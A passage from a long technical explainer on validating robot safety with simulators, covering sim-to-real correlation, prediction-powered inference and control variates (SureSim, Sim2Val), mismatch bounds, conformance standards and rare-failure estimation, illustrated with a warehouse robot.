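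Simulators can do much worse when someone other than their developers tests them. Kim and colleagues report that an earlier simulator, PolaRiS, showed strong sim-to-real correlation. When Ranawaka and colleagues compared PolaRiS with their own simulator, its Pearson correlation was more than 0.59 lower than theirs, or about 0.32 at most. Part of the difference is probably because Ranawaka and colleagues didn't train the policies on simulated data, which Kim and colleagues say PolaRiS requires. Ranawaka and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system. Both results could be right, but a team with new policies and a new scene should expect a lower correlation than a simulator's developers publish.

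### Which decisions each measure can support

| Measure | What the makers can use it for |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | Deciding which candidates to try first on hardware |
| MMRV | Limiting the cost of picking the wrong candidate |
| Pearson correlation | Judging whether a straight-line correction to the simulated rates is worth trying |
| Calibration error | Judging how far to trust a simulated rate for a similar policy in similar conditions |

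MMRV limits how much worse the policy chosen in simulation can be than the best one. Suppose the policy with the lowest simulated collision rate is *g* points worse than the best one in reality. The simulator has then ranked those two policies in the wrong order, so each adds at least *g* to the sum in the MMRV formula, and *g* is at most *n*/2 times the MMRV. For the swapping simulator, the limit is 4 points. The makers would pick C, which collides twice as often as D, a difference of 2 points. In *SimFoundry*, the MMRV of 0.018 over five types of policy means that picking the top policy in simulation would lose at most 4.5 points of success on average across the tasks. That is a small loss for a robot that clears tables, but far too large for one with a collision limit of 1%.

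Measures of ranking cannot show that a collision rate is below a limit. Calibration error is closer to what a safety officer needs, but measuring it requires knowing the physical failure rates, and finding those takes as many trials as the direct test the simulator was supposed to replace. A small average error also does not show that the simulator predicts rare failures accurately.

The makers can still save a lot of physical testing with a simulator that only ranks policies well. If they split their 300 trials evenly among four policies, each gets 75, and even a policy with no collisions has an upper bound of 3.9%. If they instead choose one policy in simulation and give it all 300 trials, the upper bound with no collisions is 0.99%. If the simulated ranking was wrong, they would have missed a better policy, but the bound would still be valid because they chose the policy before the physical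 trials began.

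## How can a few physical trials correct a simulator's errors?

A simulator that ranks policies correctly may still be wrong about how often each one succeeds. If the makers run some situations both physically and in simulation, they can measure the average error and subtract it from the simulator's estimate. Because the method estimates averages, this section uses the share of bins the warehouse robot delivers on time as its example instead of the robot's collision rate.

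### Adding the measured error back

Suppose a million simulated runs put the on-time share at 86%, and the makers then use their 300 physical trials as paired trials.

| 300 paired trials | On time in simulation | Late in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| On time physically | 234 | 6 |
| Late physically | 21 | 39 |

The real robot was on time in 240 of the 300 situations, or 80%. The simulated robot was on time in 255 of the same situations, or 85%. The *rectifier*, which is the average of the physical outcomes minus the average of the simulated ones, is therefore −5 percentage points. Adding it to the 86% from the million runs gives a corrected estimate of 81%.

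The physical trials alone give 80%. The simulator helps estimate whether the 300 situations in those trials were harder or easier than average. The simulated robot did slightly worse in them than in the full million, which suggests that they happened to be slightly harder, so the corrected estimate is higher.

Write *F* for a physical score, *G* for the simulated score in the same situation, and *G′* for the score in a situation that the makers only simulate. With *n* paired trials and *k* further simulated runs, the estimate is

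$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - G_i)$$

This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, a method for combining a few true measurements with many machine-learning predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). One use is sorting galaxies, where people label a few images and a vision program labels the rest. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians already had the same formula for a mean, called the "difference estimator".

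### Why a poor simulator does not bias the estimate

If the makers repeated the whole exercise many times, the simulated runs would average to the simulator's own mean, $\mathbb{E}[G]$, and the rectifier would average to the physical mean minus that same number. The simulator's mean cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \big(\mathbb{E}[F]-\mathbb{E}[G]\big) = \mathbb{E}[F]$$

A poor simulator, even one that decides each outcome by tossing a coin, makes the estimate vary more but does not shift its average.

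The cancellation works only if $\mathbb{E}[G]$ is the same number in both places, so the paired situations have to be a random sample from the same distribution as the others. The safest procedure is to draw the full list of situations from the operating distribution first and then pick at random which ones to run physically. Suppose the simulator overestimates the on-time share by 2 points on dry floors and by 32 on wet ones. If a tenth of runs are on wet floors, the average error is 5 points. If the makers pair only dry situations because they are easier to set up, they measure an error of 2 points and report 84% instead of 81%, no matter how many simulated runs they add.

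The makers also have to finish tuning the simulator before they collect the pairs, or the rectifier will understate its error elsewhere.

### Weighting the simulator

Subtracting a noisy simulated score from a noisy physical one can add scatter instead of removing it. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(F-G) = \mathrm{Var}(F)+\mathrm{Var}(G)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)$$

If physical and simulated scores vary equally, this is smaller than Var(*F*) only when their correlation across situations is above 0.5.

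A published test of the method seems to fall below that level. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* (a different work from the N-SCORE paper with the same main title), had a robot arm grasp a letter-shaped object. They combined 20 paired trials with 1,000 simulated runs, using three separate sets of pairs. For one policy, the physical trials alone gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75%, while the corrected estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%. The success rate in 300 separate physical runs was 65%. The standard deviation across the three sets fell from 11.5 points to 2.6, but three sets are too few to measure a spread well. The simulated and real robots disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs, and their correlation was only about 0.32. By the formula above, the correction should have slightly increased the spread,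 from about 10 points to 12. The result is therefore weak evidence that the simulator helped.

The remedy is to give the simulator a weight, $\beta$:

$$\hat\mu_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i + \beta\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i\right)$$

A weight of 1 gives the previous estimate, and a weight of 0 leaves the simulator out. The quantity in brackets averages to zero, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a *control variate*. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to train policies instead of testing them.

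The best weight is $\frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$. For the warehouse it is 0.78, which gives an estimate of 80.8%. In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues prove that the variance with the best weight is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F)$$

Here *n* is the number of paired trials, *k* is the number of further simulated runs, Var(*F*) is the variance of a single physical score, and $\rho$ is the correlation between physical and simulated scores across situations for one policy. A high correlation across policies does not guarantee a high $\rho$.

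The warehouse's 300 pairs have a correlation of 0.70.

| Further simulated runs | Spread of the estimate | Equivalent number of physical trials alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 points | 300 |
| 300 | 2.0 points | 397 |
| 3,000 | 1.7 points | 541 |
| 30,000 | 1.66 points | 583 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.65 points | 588 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few thousand simulation runs. With unlimited simulation, the fraction $k/(k+n)$ reaches 1 and the variance falls to $1-0.7^2$, or 51%, of its original value. So however many simulations are run, it takes at least 153 paired trials to match the precision of 300 physical trials alone.

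The simulator predicted 91% of the outcomes correctly, but the correlation is 0.7 because most bins arrive on time in both settings. A simulator that guessed at random in the same proportions would agree with the real robot 71% of the time.

| Correlation | Paired trials needed to match 300 physical ones |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 273 |
| 0.5 | 225 |
| 0.7 | 153 |
| 0.9 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 6 |

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the rule of thumb that the number of true outcomes needed falls by a fraction about equal to the square of the correlation between predictions and true outcomes. They also show that when both scores are success or failure, no other unbiased method using the same predictions does better in large samples, so the makers need better predictions to reduce the number of true outcomes further.

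### How many simulated runs are worth buying

Engineers first used these methods to correct many runs of a fast, crude simulation with a few runs of a slow, detailed one. The general name is *multifidelity* estimation. In *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators*, Rex and Qian (2026) call the division of the budget between the models an important design choice.

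The *multifidelity Monte Carlo* method has a formula for this choice, set out in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018). If a physical trial costs $c_F$ and a simulated run costs $c_G$, the best number of simulated runs per physical trial is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{c_F\,\rho^2}{c_G\,(1-\rho^2)}}$$

Suppose a physical trial costs $10 and a simulated run costs one cent. With a correlation of 0.7, *r* is 31, so 300 physical trials should be paired with about 9,300 simulated runs. The simulated runs would cost about $93, and the physical trials $3,000. A million simulated runs would be the right number only if a physical trial cost about 11.6 million times as much as a simulated run.

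If the makers have more than one simulator, they can decide how many times to run each by weighing its cost against its correlation with the physical result, as *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) explains. For example, a detailed simulator might cost 10 cents a run and have a correlation of 0.7, while a crude one costs a tenth of a cent and has a correlation of 0.5. The best mix is then about 7 detailed runs and 70 crude ones per physical trial.

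### SureSim on a robot arm

In 2025, Badithela and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to robot testing, calling their method SureSim. They had trained a policy on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital copy of each from a single photograph.

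Each object counted as one paired trial. Its physical score was the average of five runs from different starting positions, with partial credit for a grasp that did not lead to a correct placement. Its simulated score was the average of 100 runs from nearby positions. Each analysis used 60 pairs and therefore 300 physical runs, as many as the warehouse robot's makers have. The researchers supplemented these pairs with up to 700 simulated objects from a public library, and repeated the analysis for 100 random selections of 60 objects.

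The correlation averaged 0.72. With physical trials alone, the 90% confidence interval for the mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.187 wide. Adding simulations of 700 further objects narrowed it to 0.16. Because an interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, physical testing alone would need about 82 objects to reach that width, which fits the reported saving of over 25% of hardware trials. Under the variance formula, the saving could be 48% for these numbers. Much of the difference is probably because the interval is made wider to stay valid for small samples.

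The researchers also tested a second policy, a general-purpose one they had adapted to the task. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was a little over 20%. When they left out the fourth position, which was the hardest, the correlation dropped to −0.05 and no version of the method beat physical trials alone. The simulated scores reflected the difficulty of the fourth position but did not predict which of the remaining runs would go wrong. The policy's mean score on the three easier positions was 0.98, so there were few failures left to predict. The variance of the difference between physical and simulated scores was 0.029, twice the variance of the physical scores.

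Testers do not know the correlation in advance, so Badithela and colleagues offer a hedged version that limits the damage from a poor simulator. It assigns three quarters of the error allowance to the combined interval and the rest to an interval computed from physical trials alone.

### Sim2Val on cars and a four-legged robot

Luo and colleagues used control variates on recorded drives, which a simulator rebuilt from the cars' sensor logs. For 138 drives through intersections, they compared the car's closest distance to another vehicle in reality and in simulation, and added 781 drives that they only simulated. This cut the variance of the estimated mean by 82.9%. Reaching the same variance with physical data alone would have taken 807 drives. Across the other combinations of road type and measurement, the reductions ranged from 69.5% to 81.7%.

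The correlation for the intersection distances was 0.995, far higher than SureSim's. A high correlation is probably easier to get when replaying a recorded drive, since the positions of the other cars come from the recording. The correlation was so high that the number of simulated runs was what limited the reduction in variance. With 781 simulated runs, even a perfect correlation would have cut the variance by only 85%, whereas a correlation of 0.995 with unlimited simulated runs would have cut it by 99%.

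The four-legged robot was a much harder case. Its policy had to walk at a commanded velocity, and the score was its average error over two seconds. With 200 paired trials and 400 further simulated ones, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%.

Luo and colleagues then tried to improve the estimate without changing the simulator. They used 50 of the pairs to learn a mapping that predicts the physical error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity, and used its predictions as the control variate. The correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance was only 5.7% lower than with the physical trials alone, because those 50 pairs were no longer available for the estimate. Using 40 pairs for the mapping gave a 6.0% reduction.

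They say that matching this without simulation would have taken 38% more physical tests. That figure seems to come from comparing 200 physical trials with the 145 pairs that the formula requires at a correlation of 0.62, and it leaves out the 50 pairs used for the mapping. If those are included, the saving is about five trials.

A mapping is more useful when it can be trained on other data. If this one had been trained on an earlier robot's trials and worked equally well, all 200 pairs would have remained available for the estimate, and the variance would have fallen by about a quarter. There is some evidence that mappings can transfer. In a separate test, which used a driving simulation that needs little computation to predict the results of one that needs much more, a mapping learned entirely from other kinds of traffic situation improved the correlation between the two.

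### The dispute over confidence intervals

The variance formula assumes the makers know the correlation and the best weight. In practice they estimate both from the paired trials, usually the same ones they use to estimate the mean. Luo and colleagues reuse the trials in this way, then put the estimated variance into a standard interval formula. They say this reuse introduces only a very small bias, and that separate data can remove it.

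Badithela and colleagues object that such intervals can miss the true mean too often when there are few pairs. One formula in *Sim2Val* is Chebyshev's inequality, under which an estimate lands more than 3.2 standard deviations from its average at most 10% of the time. This bound is conservative if the standard deviation is right, but a small sample can give too low a value, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

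They tested this by comparing a simulator with itself under different lighting, treating one version as reality. As they added simulated runs, the control-variate intervals contained the "true" mean less often. That test is not decisive, because they calculated the true mean from 400 runs, which leaves it uncertain by about 1.7 points, more than the spread of about 1.1 in the estimate being tested. Their second test is more convincing, because it used artificial numbers with a known mean. With 100 pairs and up to 10,000 extra simulated values, the control-variate intervals missed the mean too often in the same settings where they were narrower than SureSim's.

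Mani and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. They prove that the usual variance estimate is always lower than the one from true outcomes alone, even if the predictions are pure noise. Two unrelated lists of 20 numbers nearly always show some correlation by chance, and the formula lowers the variance estimate as if that correlation were real. In an experiment with protein data, where the true correlation was 0.81, intervals from 20 labelled examples contained the true mean only 87% of the time, less often than intervals computed without predictions.

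Estimating the weight also reduces precision. For normally distributed scores, Mani and colleagues show that the estimate improves on physical trials alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 pairs and 0.071 with 200. The four-legged robot's correlation is almost exactly 0.071, so even the 0.3% reduction there may not be real.

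Confidence intervals can be unreliable even with larger samples. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 95% intervals contained the true value only 78.6% of the time when a tenth of the sample had true outcomes and the analysis took no precautions. Either correcting the variance or using *cross-fitting* brought this close to 95%. In cross-fitting, the analyst splits the labelled data, tunes the method on one part and applies it to the other, then swaps the parts and averages the results.

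The criticism applies to how testers calculate the interval, not to control variates themselves. A team can cross-fit the weight or fix it at a value from an earlier test campaign. Either method keeps the estimate unbiased, though the interval may still rely on an approximation.

### Intervals that hold for small samples

SureSim's intervals are *finite-sample*, meaning that their error rate stays within the stated rate for any number of trials, whereas the error rate of an *asymptotic* interval only approaches the stated rate as the number of trials grows. SureSim's intervals use the same kind of betting as the anytime-valid tests.

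SureSim gives every situation a corrected score. If a situation is only simulated, its corrected score is the simulated score. If it is also tested physically, SureSim adds the physical score minus the simulated score, multiplied by $(n+k)/n$ because the $n$ pairs have to represent all $n+k$ situations. The estimate is the average of the corrected scores. SureSim then bets against each candidate value of the true mean, both that the mean is higher and that it is lower. With a 10% error allowance, it removes a candidate from the interval when the bets against it turn 1 unit into 10.

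The method requires only that the scores have known limits, such as 0 and 1. It doesn't need an estimate of the variance or normally distributed data. But the multiplication widens those limits. With 60 pairs among 760 situations, each physical difference is multiplied by 12.7, so a corrected score can range from about −12 to 13. This wider range requires smaller bets to avoid ruin, which makes the interval wider.

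An older variant calculates one interval for the rectifier and another for the simulated mean, then adds them. It was less efficient in these experiments and needed many more simulated runs to perform as well.

Finite-sample intervals have a further advantage when a claim needs very high confidence. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99.99% makes a Chebyshev interval 32 times wider, but a betting interval only about two or three times wider. A cross-fitted control variate is probably good enough for a rough comparison during development, but the finite-sample interval is worth its extra width in a safety case built on 60 pairs.

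### Recreating each physical trial

Every pair requires a simulated copy of a physical situation. Badithela and colleagues scanned the background, copied the table's texture, aligned the robot's base by hand and reused the real cameras' calibration settings. Xu, Zhang and colleagues scanned the workspace with a phone. The warehouse robot's makers would have to record the load, the state of the floor, the dummy's clothing and its path, and reproduce them in simulation.

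The simulated situations without a physical partner must come from the same distribution as the pairs, which is hard to arrange. SureSim's extra objects came from a library, not from the 120 real objects. In the test with four starting positions, the simulated policy scored 0.82 on copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the library objects. The correction therefore lowers the estimate from the physical average of about 0.83 to about 0.78. This shift is right if the library represents the objects the robot will meet, but if the real objects do, it is a bias that the confidence interval doesn't cover. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and call for large shared collections of real objects with matching digital models.

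Chance also limits the correlation. A robot can succeed and then fail from what looks like the same starting position, so even a perfect simulator could not predict every run. Averaging several simulated runs of each situation raises the correlation. Suppose the simulator gives every situation exactly the right chance of success, and single simulated runs have a correlation of 0.5 with single physical ones. Replacing each simulated run with the average of many raises the correlation to 0.71, and the possible saving from 25% to 50%. The 100 simulated runs per object in SureSim serve this purpose and require no extra physical trials.

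SureSim and *Sim2Val* estimate average performance. An on-time average of 81% could come from 90% on dry floors and 0% on wet ones, if a tenth of runs are on wet floors. Luo and colleagues note that safety also depends on reliability across conditions and on the worst outcomes, which their method does not measure. The gains also shrink for rare failures such as collisions, because the simulator would have to predict which few runs end in one.

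## Can the mismatch between simulator and hardware itself be bounded?

Correcting an average is of little use for collisions if none of the 300 physical trials ends in one. But the makers can measure how far the real robot strayed from the simulator's prediction in every trial, even when nobody was at risk. If they can show that this distance almost never exceeds 12 centimetres, they can require the policy to keep at least that far from people in the simulator.

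### Measuring how far two runs diverge

The replay test, which runs a physical trial's recorded commands in the simulator, gives the simplest measure. If $s_t$ is the robot's state (such as its position and heading) at step *t* of *T*, the *replay error* is

$$E_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2$$

Aljalbout and colleagues describe this replay test as a quick diagnostic that needs only logged data. It has two faults as evidence for a safety claim. First, averaging hides brief, large errors. A simulator that is 1 centimetre off at 99 moments and 30 centimetres off at one has a root-mean-square error of only 3.2 centimetres, and that one moment may be when a person is in the way. Second, replaying allows small errors to build up when the policy would have corrected them. An error of one degree in heading puts the robot 17 centimetres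 off course after 10 metres, whereas a policy that can see the aisle would steer back.

The makers can instead run the policy in both places and record the largest distance between the two robots at any moment, which is a *trajectory discrepancy*:

$$D = \max_{t}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|$$

This includes errors in sensing and delay, but it can exaggerate the danger. A robot that follows the right path at 2 metres per second, but a tenth of a second late, is always 20 centimetres behind the simulated one. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) therefore measures distance in time as well as in space. If the real robot passes the dummy on the left and the simulated one passes on the right, *D* may also be over a metre although both runs are safe. For the warehouse, a more useful *D* is the amount by which the robot's smallest clearance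 from a person in the real run falls short of its smallest clearance in the simulated run.

### The largest of 300 discrepancies

Suppose the largest discrepancy in the 300 trials is 12 centimetres. A new trial could exceed it, but the makers can put an upper bound on how often that happens without knowing anything about how discrepancies are distributed.

Let $d_\varepsilon$ be the discrepancy that a share $\varepsilon$ of all runs exceed. The makers don't know this number, but it is fixed. If the largest of their *N* discrepancies is at least $d_\varepsilon$, then at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new runs will exceed it. The largest is below $d_\varepsilon$ only if all *N* trials fell below, and for independent trials the chance of that is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The bound therefore covers a new run with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, at a confidence of

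$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With 300 trials and $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the confidence is 95.1%. This is the rule of three again, with "exceeds the largest discrepancy so far" in place of "ends in a collision". About 95% of sets of 300 trials would give a bound that holds for at least 99% of future runs.

Because the bound is the largest discrepancy observed, it can depend on a single unusual run. Using the second-largest discrepancy instead may give a much smaller bound, but up to 1.6% of runs could exceed it, the same figure as for one collision in 300 trials.

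### Testing the policy with the disturbance added

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, applied the largest-of-*N* result to a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and to a four-legged robot. The simulator modeled each robot as a point that moves forward at the commanded speed and turns at the commanded rate. They sent each robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and compared its position and heading one step later with the model's prediction. They let the robot keep running between measurements so that successive samples would be close to independent, although they argue for this rather than prove it.

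They then added the mismatch to the model. If $\hat f$ is the model's prediction from state $x_j$ and command $u_j$, and $\Lambda$ is the largest discrepancy they measured, the altered simulator is

$$x_{j+1} = \hat f(x_j,u_j) + d_j, \qquad \|d_j\|\le\Lambda$$

The altered simulator draws a new random disturbance $d_j$ at every step. A policy passed if it stayed safe in all 300 random scenarios. By the same formula, passing gives 95% confidence that the policy is safe in at least 99% of runs in the altered simulator.

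| | Robotarium | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one step | 0.033 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Measurements used for the bound | 600 | 100 |
| Share of steps within the bound, at 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Hardware runs afterwards | 40, all successful | 10, all successful |

Akella and colleagues made 2,400 measurements on the Robotarium, and the bound from the first 600 covered at least 99.5% of the full set. They tried at least ten sets of controllers on each machine before choosing one. Each extra attempt increased the chance of passing by luck, but 20,000 further simulated scenarios confirmed the result for both final choices.

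The hardware runs were a fair test of the whole procedure, with no prior tuning on hardware, randomly placed obstacles and, on the Robotarium, three other moving robots. But 40 successes rule out only failure rates above 7.2%, and 10 successes rule out only those above 26%, so the runs are too few to confirm a 99% success rate on hardware.

### From one step to a whole run

The Robotarium bound covers 99.5% of single steps, but a run in those tests could last 200 steps. If steps exceeded the bound independently, 63% of runs would contain at least one that did. Such a run need not crash, but the simulated check no longer covers it. To guarantee that 99% of 200-step runs stay within the bound, without assuming independence, the tester has to limit the share of steps that exceed it to 0.005%, which takes about 60,000 measurements.

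Random disturbances also mostly cancel out over a run, but real ones may not. Suppose the mismatch is at most 1 centimetre per step in the direction of travel. Over 50 steps, independent disturbances drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 centimetre typically add up to about 4 centimetres. If a wet floor carries the robot 1 centimetre too far at every step, the total error is 50 centimetres. The random check would almost never produce that case, even though every step is within the bound.

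*Reachability analysis* is a stricter check that considers every sequence of disturbances the bound allows. It computes the set of all positions the robot could be in at each moment. If the robot wouldn't touch a person in any of those positions, no permitted sequence leads to a collision. This method doesn't rely on random draws, but the sets can grow quickly.

The warehouse robot's makers can avoid the accumulation problem by measuring *D* over whole runs, so that each of the 300 trials gives one number. If the largest shortfall in clearance is *m*, a collision requires either that the simulated clearance was *m* or less, or that the shortfall was greater than *m*. The collision probability *p* therefore satisfies

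$$p \;\le\; \Pr(\text{simulated clearance} \le m) + \Pr(D > m)$$

The million simulated runs give the first term almost exactly. If 0.4% of them have a clearance of 12 centimetres or less, *p* is at most 1.4%, with the other 1% coming from the physical trials. The first term is wrong unless the simulated people move as real people do in the warehouse.

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, had earlier used a similar subtraction. They searched for a walking robot's worst simulated score and the largest difference between simulated and real scores, then subtracted that difference from the worst score. If the worst simulated clearance were 20 centimetres and the largest difference were 12, the real clearance would be at least 8. But their scores are averages over repeated runs of the same test, so the robot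 could still collide in some runs even with an 8-centimetre result.

### Which safety claims carry over

A bound on the distance between the robot's real and simulated paths is enough to support the claim "the robot never touches a person", but not every claim its makers might want to make. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare three standards a model can meet. They start from an ordinary model and enlarge its disturbances just enough to account for every recorded run.

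| Standard | What the model must allow | What carries over to the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every measured output, at each moment separately | Safety claims, such as "never enters this area" |
| Trace conformance | Every measured sequence of outputs as a whole | Claims about order and timing of outputs |
| Simulation conformance | Every measured sequence of outputs and internal states | Claims about internal states too |

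Suppose the robot in the model can pass a pillar on either side, so its reachable positions at each moment include some on the left and some on the right. A real robot that jumped from one side to the other would still satisfy reachset conformance, because each of its positions is allowed. Its makers could conclude that it never touches the pillar, but they would need trace conformance to conclude that it stays on the side it first chose.

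Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, state that reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for safety claims to carry over from the model to the real system. They add that a finite number of measurements can only check conformance for those measurements, not prove it in general. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, built reachset-conformant models for two robots touching objects. These models have to allow for uncertainty both in the movement and in the switch between free movement and contact.

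A statistical guarantee for new runs is still possible. Lützow and colleagues fit several numbers instead of one, such as separate limits for errors in position, speed and torque. If they fit *k* numbers to *N* independent runs, the confidence that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new runs falls outside the model is at least

$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

With *k* = 1, this is the largest-of-*N* bound. The bound loosens with each extra fitted number. With 300 trials and 95% confidence, at most 1% of new runs fall outside a model with one fitted number, 3.0% with five, and 6.4% with thirteen.

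They tested the method on recordings from a large KUKA industrial arm, using 200 short movements of five 0.1-second steps each. For trace conformance with seven fitted numbers, the theory guarantees that the model covers at least 96.5% of new movements on average, and it covered about 98%. This evidence comes from real hardware, but each movement lasted only half a second. The new movements also came from the same 34 recorded trajectories as those used for fitting, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of motion.

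### When the bound is too large to use

Suppose the warehouse robot is 80 centimetres wide and meets a person 50 centimetres wide in a 2-metre aisle, leaving 70 centimetres to divide between the gap to the person and the gap to the shelf. The robot can pass if the mismatch is 12 centimetres on each side, but not if it is 40. A policy that respects the larger bound has to stop and wait for every person it meets, which would keep the robot safe but might make it too slow to be worth buying.

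A larger bound on the mismatch can make a worst-case safety check impossible to pass. The Robotarium bound was 0.198, on a scale that combines metres and radians. Under the published speed limits, no command moves the model by more than about 0.1 on that scale in one step. A disturbance as large as the bound that always pushed towards an obstacle would overpower any policy, so the check would fail even if the real robot was safe.

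Stricter standards make the mismatch harder to bound. For a simulated drone, Lützow and colleagues found that simulation conformance required output sets about 1.7 times as wide as reachset conformance did. For the KUKA arm, the error estimate under simulation conformance grew without limit over several steps because friction changes sharply near zero speed. This growth came from a loose calculation, not a fault in the robot, but a verifier can't certify anything with unbounded error sets.

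### Letting the bound vary

A robot may match its simulator closely while cruising and poorly while braking hard with a full load. A single bound on the mismatch has to be large enough to cover the braking, which makes the policy too cautious everywhere else. A *simulation-gap function* replaces it with a bound $\gamma(x,u)$ that depends on the state *x* and the command *u*.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate a simulation-gap function $\gamma$ for systems with random noise. They sample closely spaced states, run each sampled state and command 1,000 times, and compare the average next state with a simple model's prediction. They then fit $\gamma$ to the differences and add an allowance for the states between samples. The size of the allowance depends on how sharply the system's behaviour can differ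 between nearby states.

The "real" system in these experiments was a high-fidelity simulator, not hardware. On a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, a controller designed with the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from one starting point. A controller based on an earlier version, which ignored noise, had 44. This shows that ignoring noise can be dangerous, but not that the method works on a physical robot. Measuring the gap from real-world data remains future work. Two related papers have the same limitation. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), which introduced the noise-free version, assumes that the detailed simulator closely approximates reality. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) represents the gap with a neural network but also uses data collected from simulators.

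The makers could still use such a function to design a policy on a simple, fast model. The simple model's distance from reality is at most its distance from the detailed simulator plus the detailed simulator's distance from reality. The makers can find the second distance only by running physical trials.

The stated guarantee for the TurtleBot, 95.95%, also applies only to the robot's average path. If half the runs clear a pillar's edge by 30 centimetres and half hit the pillar 10 centimetres inside that edge, the average path still clears it by 10 centimetres. The fitted function also hardly varied, since it limited the position error to about 11 centimetres per step and the commanded speed changed that limit by less than a millimetre. The case for letting the bound vary is sound, but this experiment gives little evidence of how much it helps.

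### Other conditions and other policies

All these bounds apply only to conditions like those in the sample. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) used a simulator to compute the regions a robot should stay in, and the real robot stayed in them apart from small deviations. When its wheels were oiled, which the simulator did not model, the robot left those regions and hit an obstacle. A mismatch bound from 300 trials with clean wheels would not have covered that run.

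Changing the policy can have the same effect as changing the floor. Suppose hard braking with a full load makes up 0.5% of the makers' random measurements and accounts for all the steps that exceed their bound. A policy that brakes hard with a full load in 10% of its steps could then exceed the bound 20 times as often as the measurements suggest. Discrepancies measured on one policy's runs cover only the states that policy visits, which is a narrower range of behaviour than random commands cover. If the makers retrain their policy because it passes too close to people, the 12 centimetres may no longer apply.

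Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, judge a new policy from real runs of an older, safe one instead of bounding the mismatch. They give more weight to runs whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to take. The simulator only proposes candidates, so a bad simulator wastes trials but does not weaken the guarantee. The method requires the two policies to be similar. If the new policy is 5% more likely to take each action in a 300-step run, that run gets a weight of about 2 million, and a few such runs would dominate the estimate. The guarantee limits a policy's average cost, not the cost of its worst run. The tests so far have used simulated benchmarks.

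Even when conditions and policy stay the same, up to 1% of runs could fall outside a bound based on 300 trials, and the calculation does not limit how far the real clearance could fall short in those runs. If the simulated robot always kept far enough away from people, the makers could claim a collision probability of at most about 1%, but they could have shown the same with 300 collision-free physical trials and no simulator. They do learn from the comparison how much room to leave around people, which they could not learn from a count of zero collisions.

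## How can simulation estimate failures too rare to see by chance?

The target collision rate for the warehouse robot is near one in a million, and its makers can run a million simulations. If the simulated robot collides that rarely, those runs will contain one collision on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. Several methods get far more information from the same computing time by making the simulated robot fail more often, then correcting for the increased failure rate. They all estimate *q*, the failure probability inside the simulator, which may differ from the physical one.

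### What plain simulation costs

*Plain Monte Carlo* draws situations at random from the operating distribution and takes the share that fail as the estimate. For a rare failure, the error matters only in proportion to *q*. An error of one in 100,000 is negligible for a rate of 1%, but it swamps a rate of one in a million. After *N* runs, the relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{Nq}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nq}}$$

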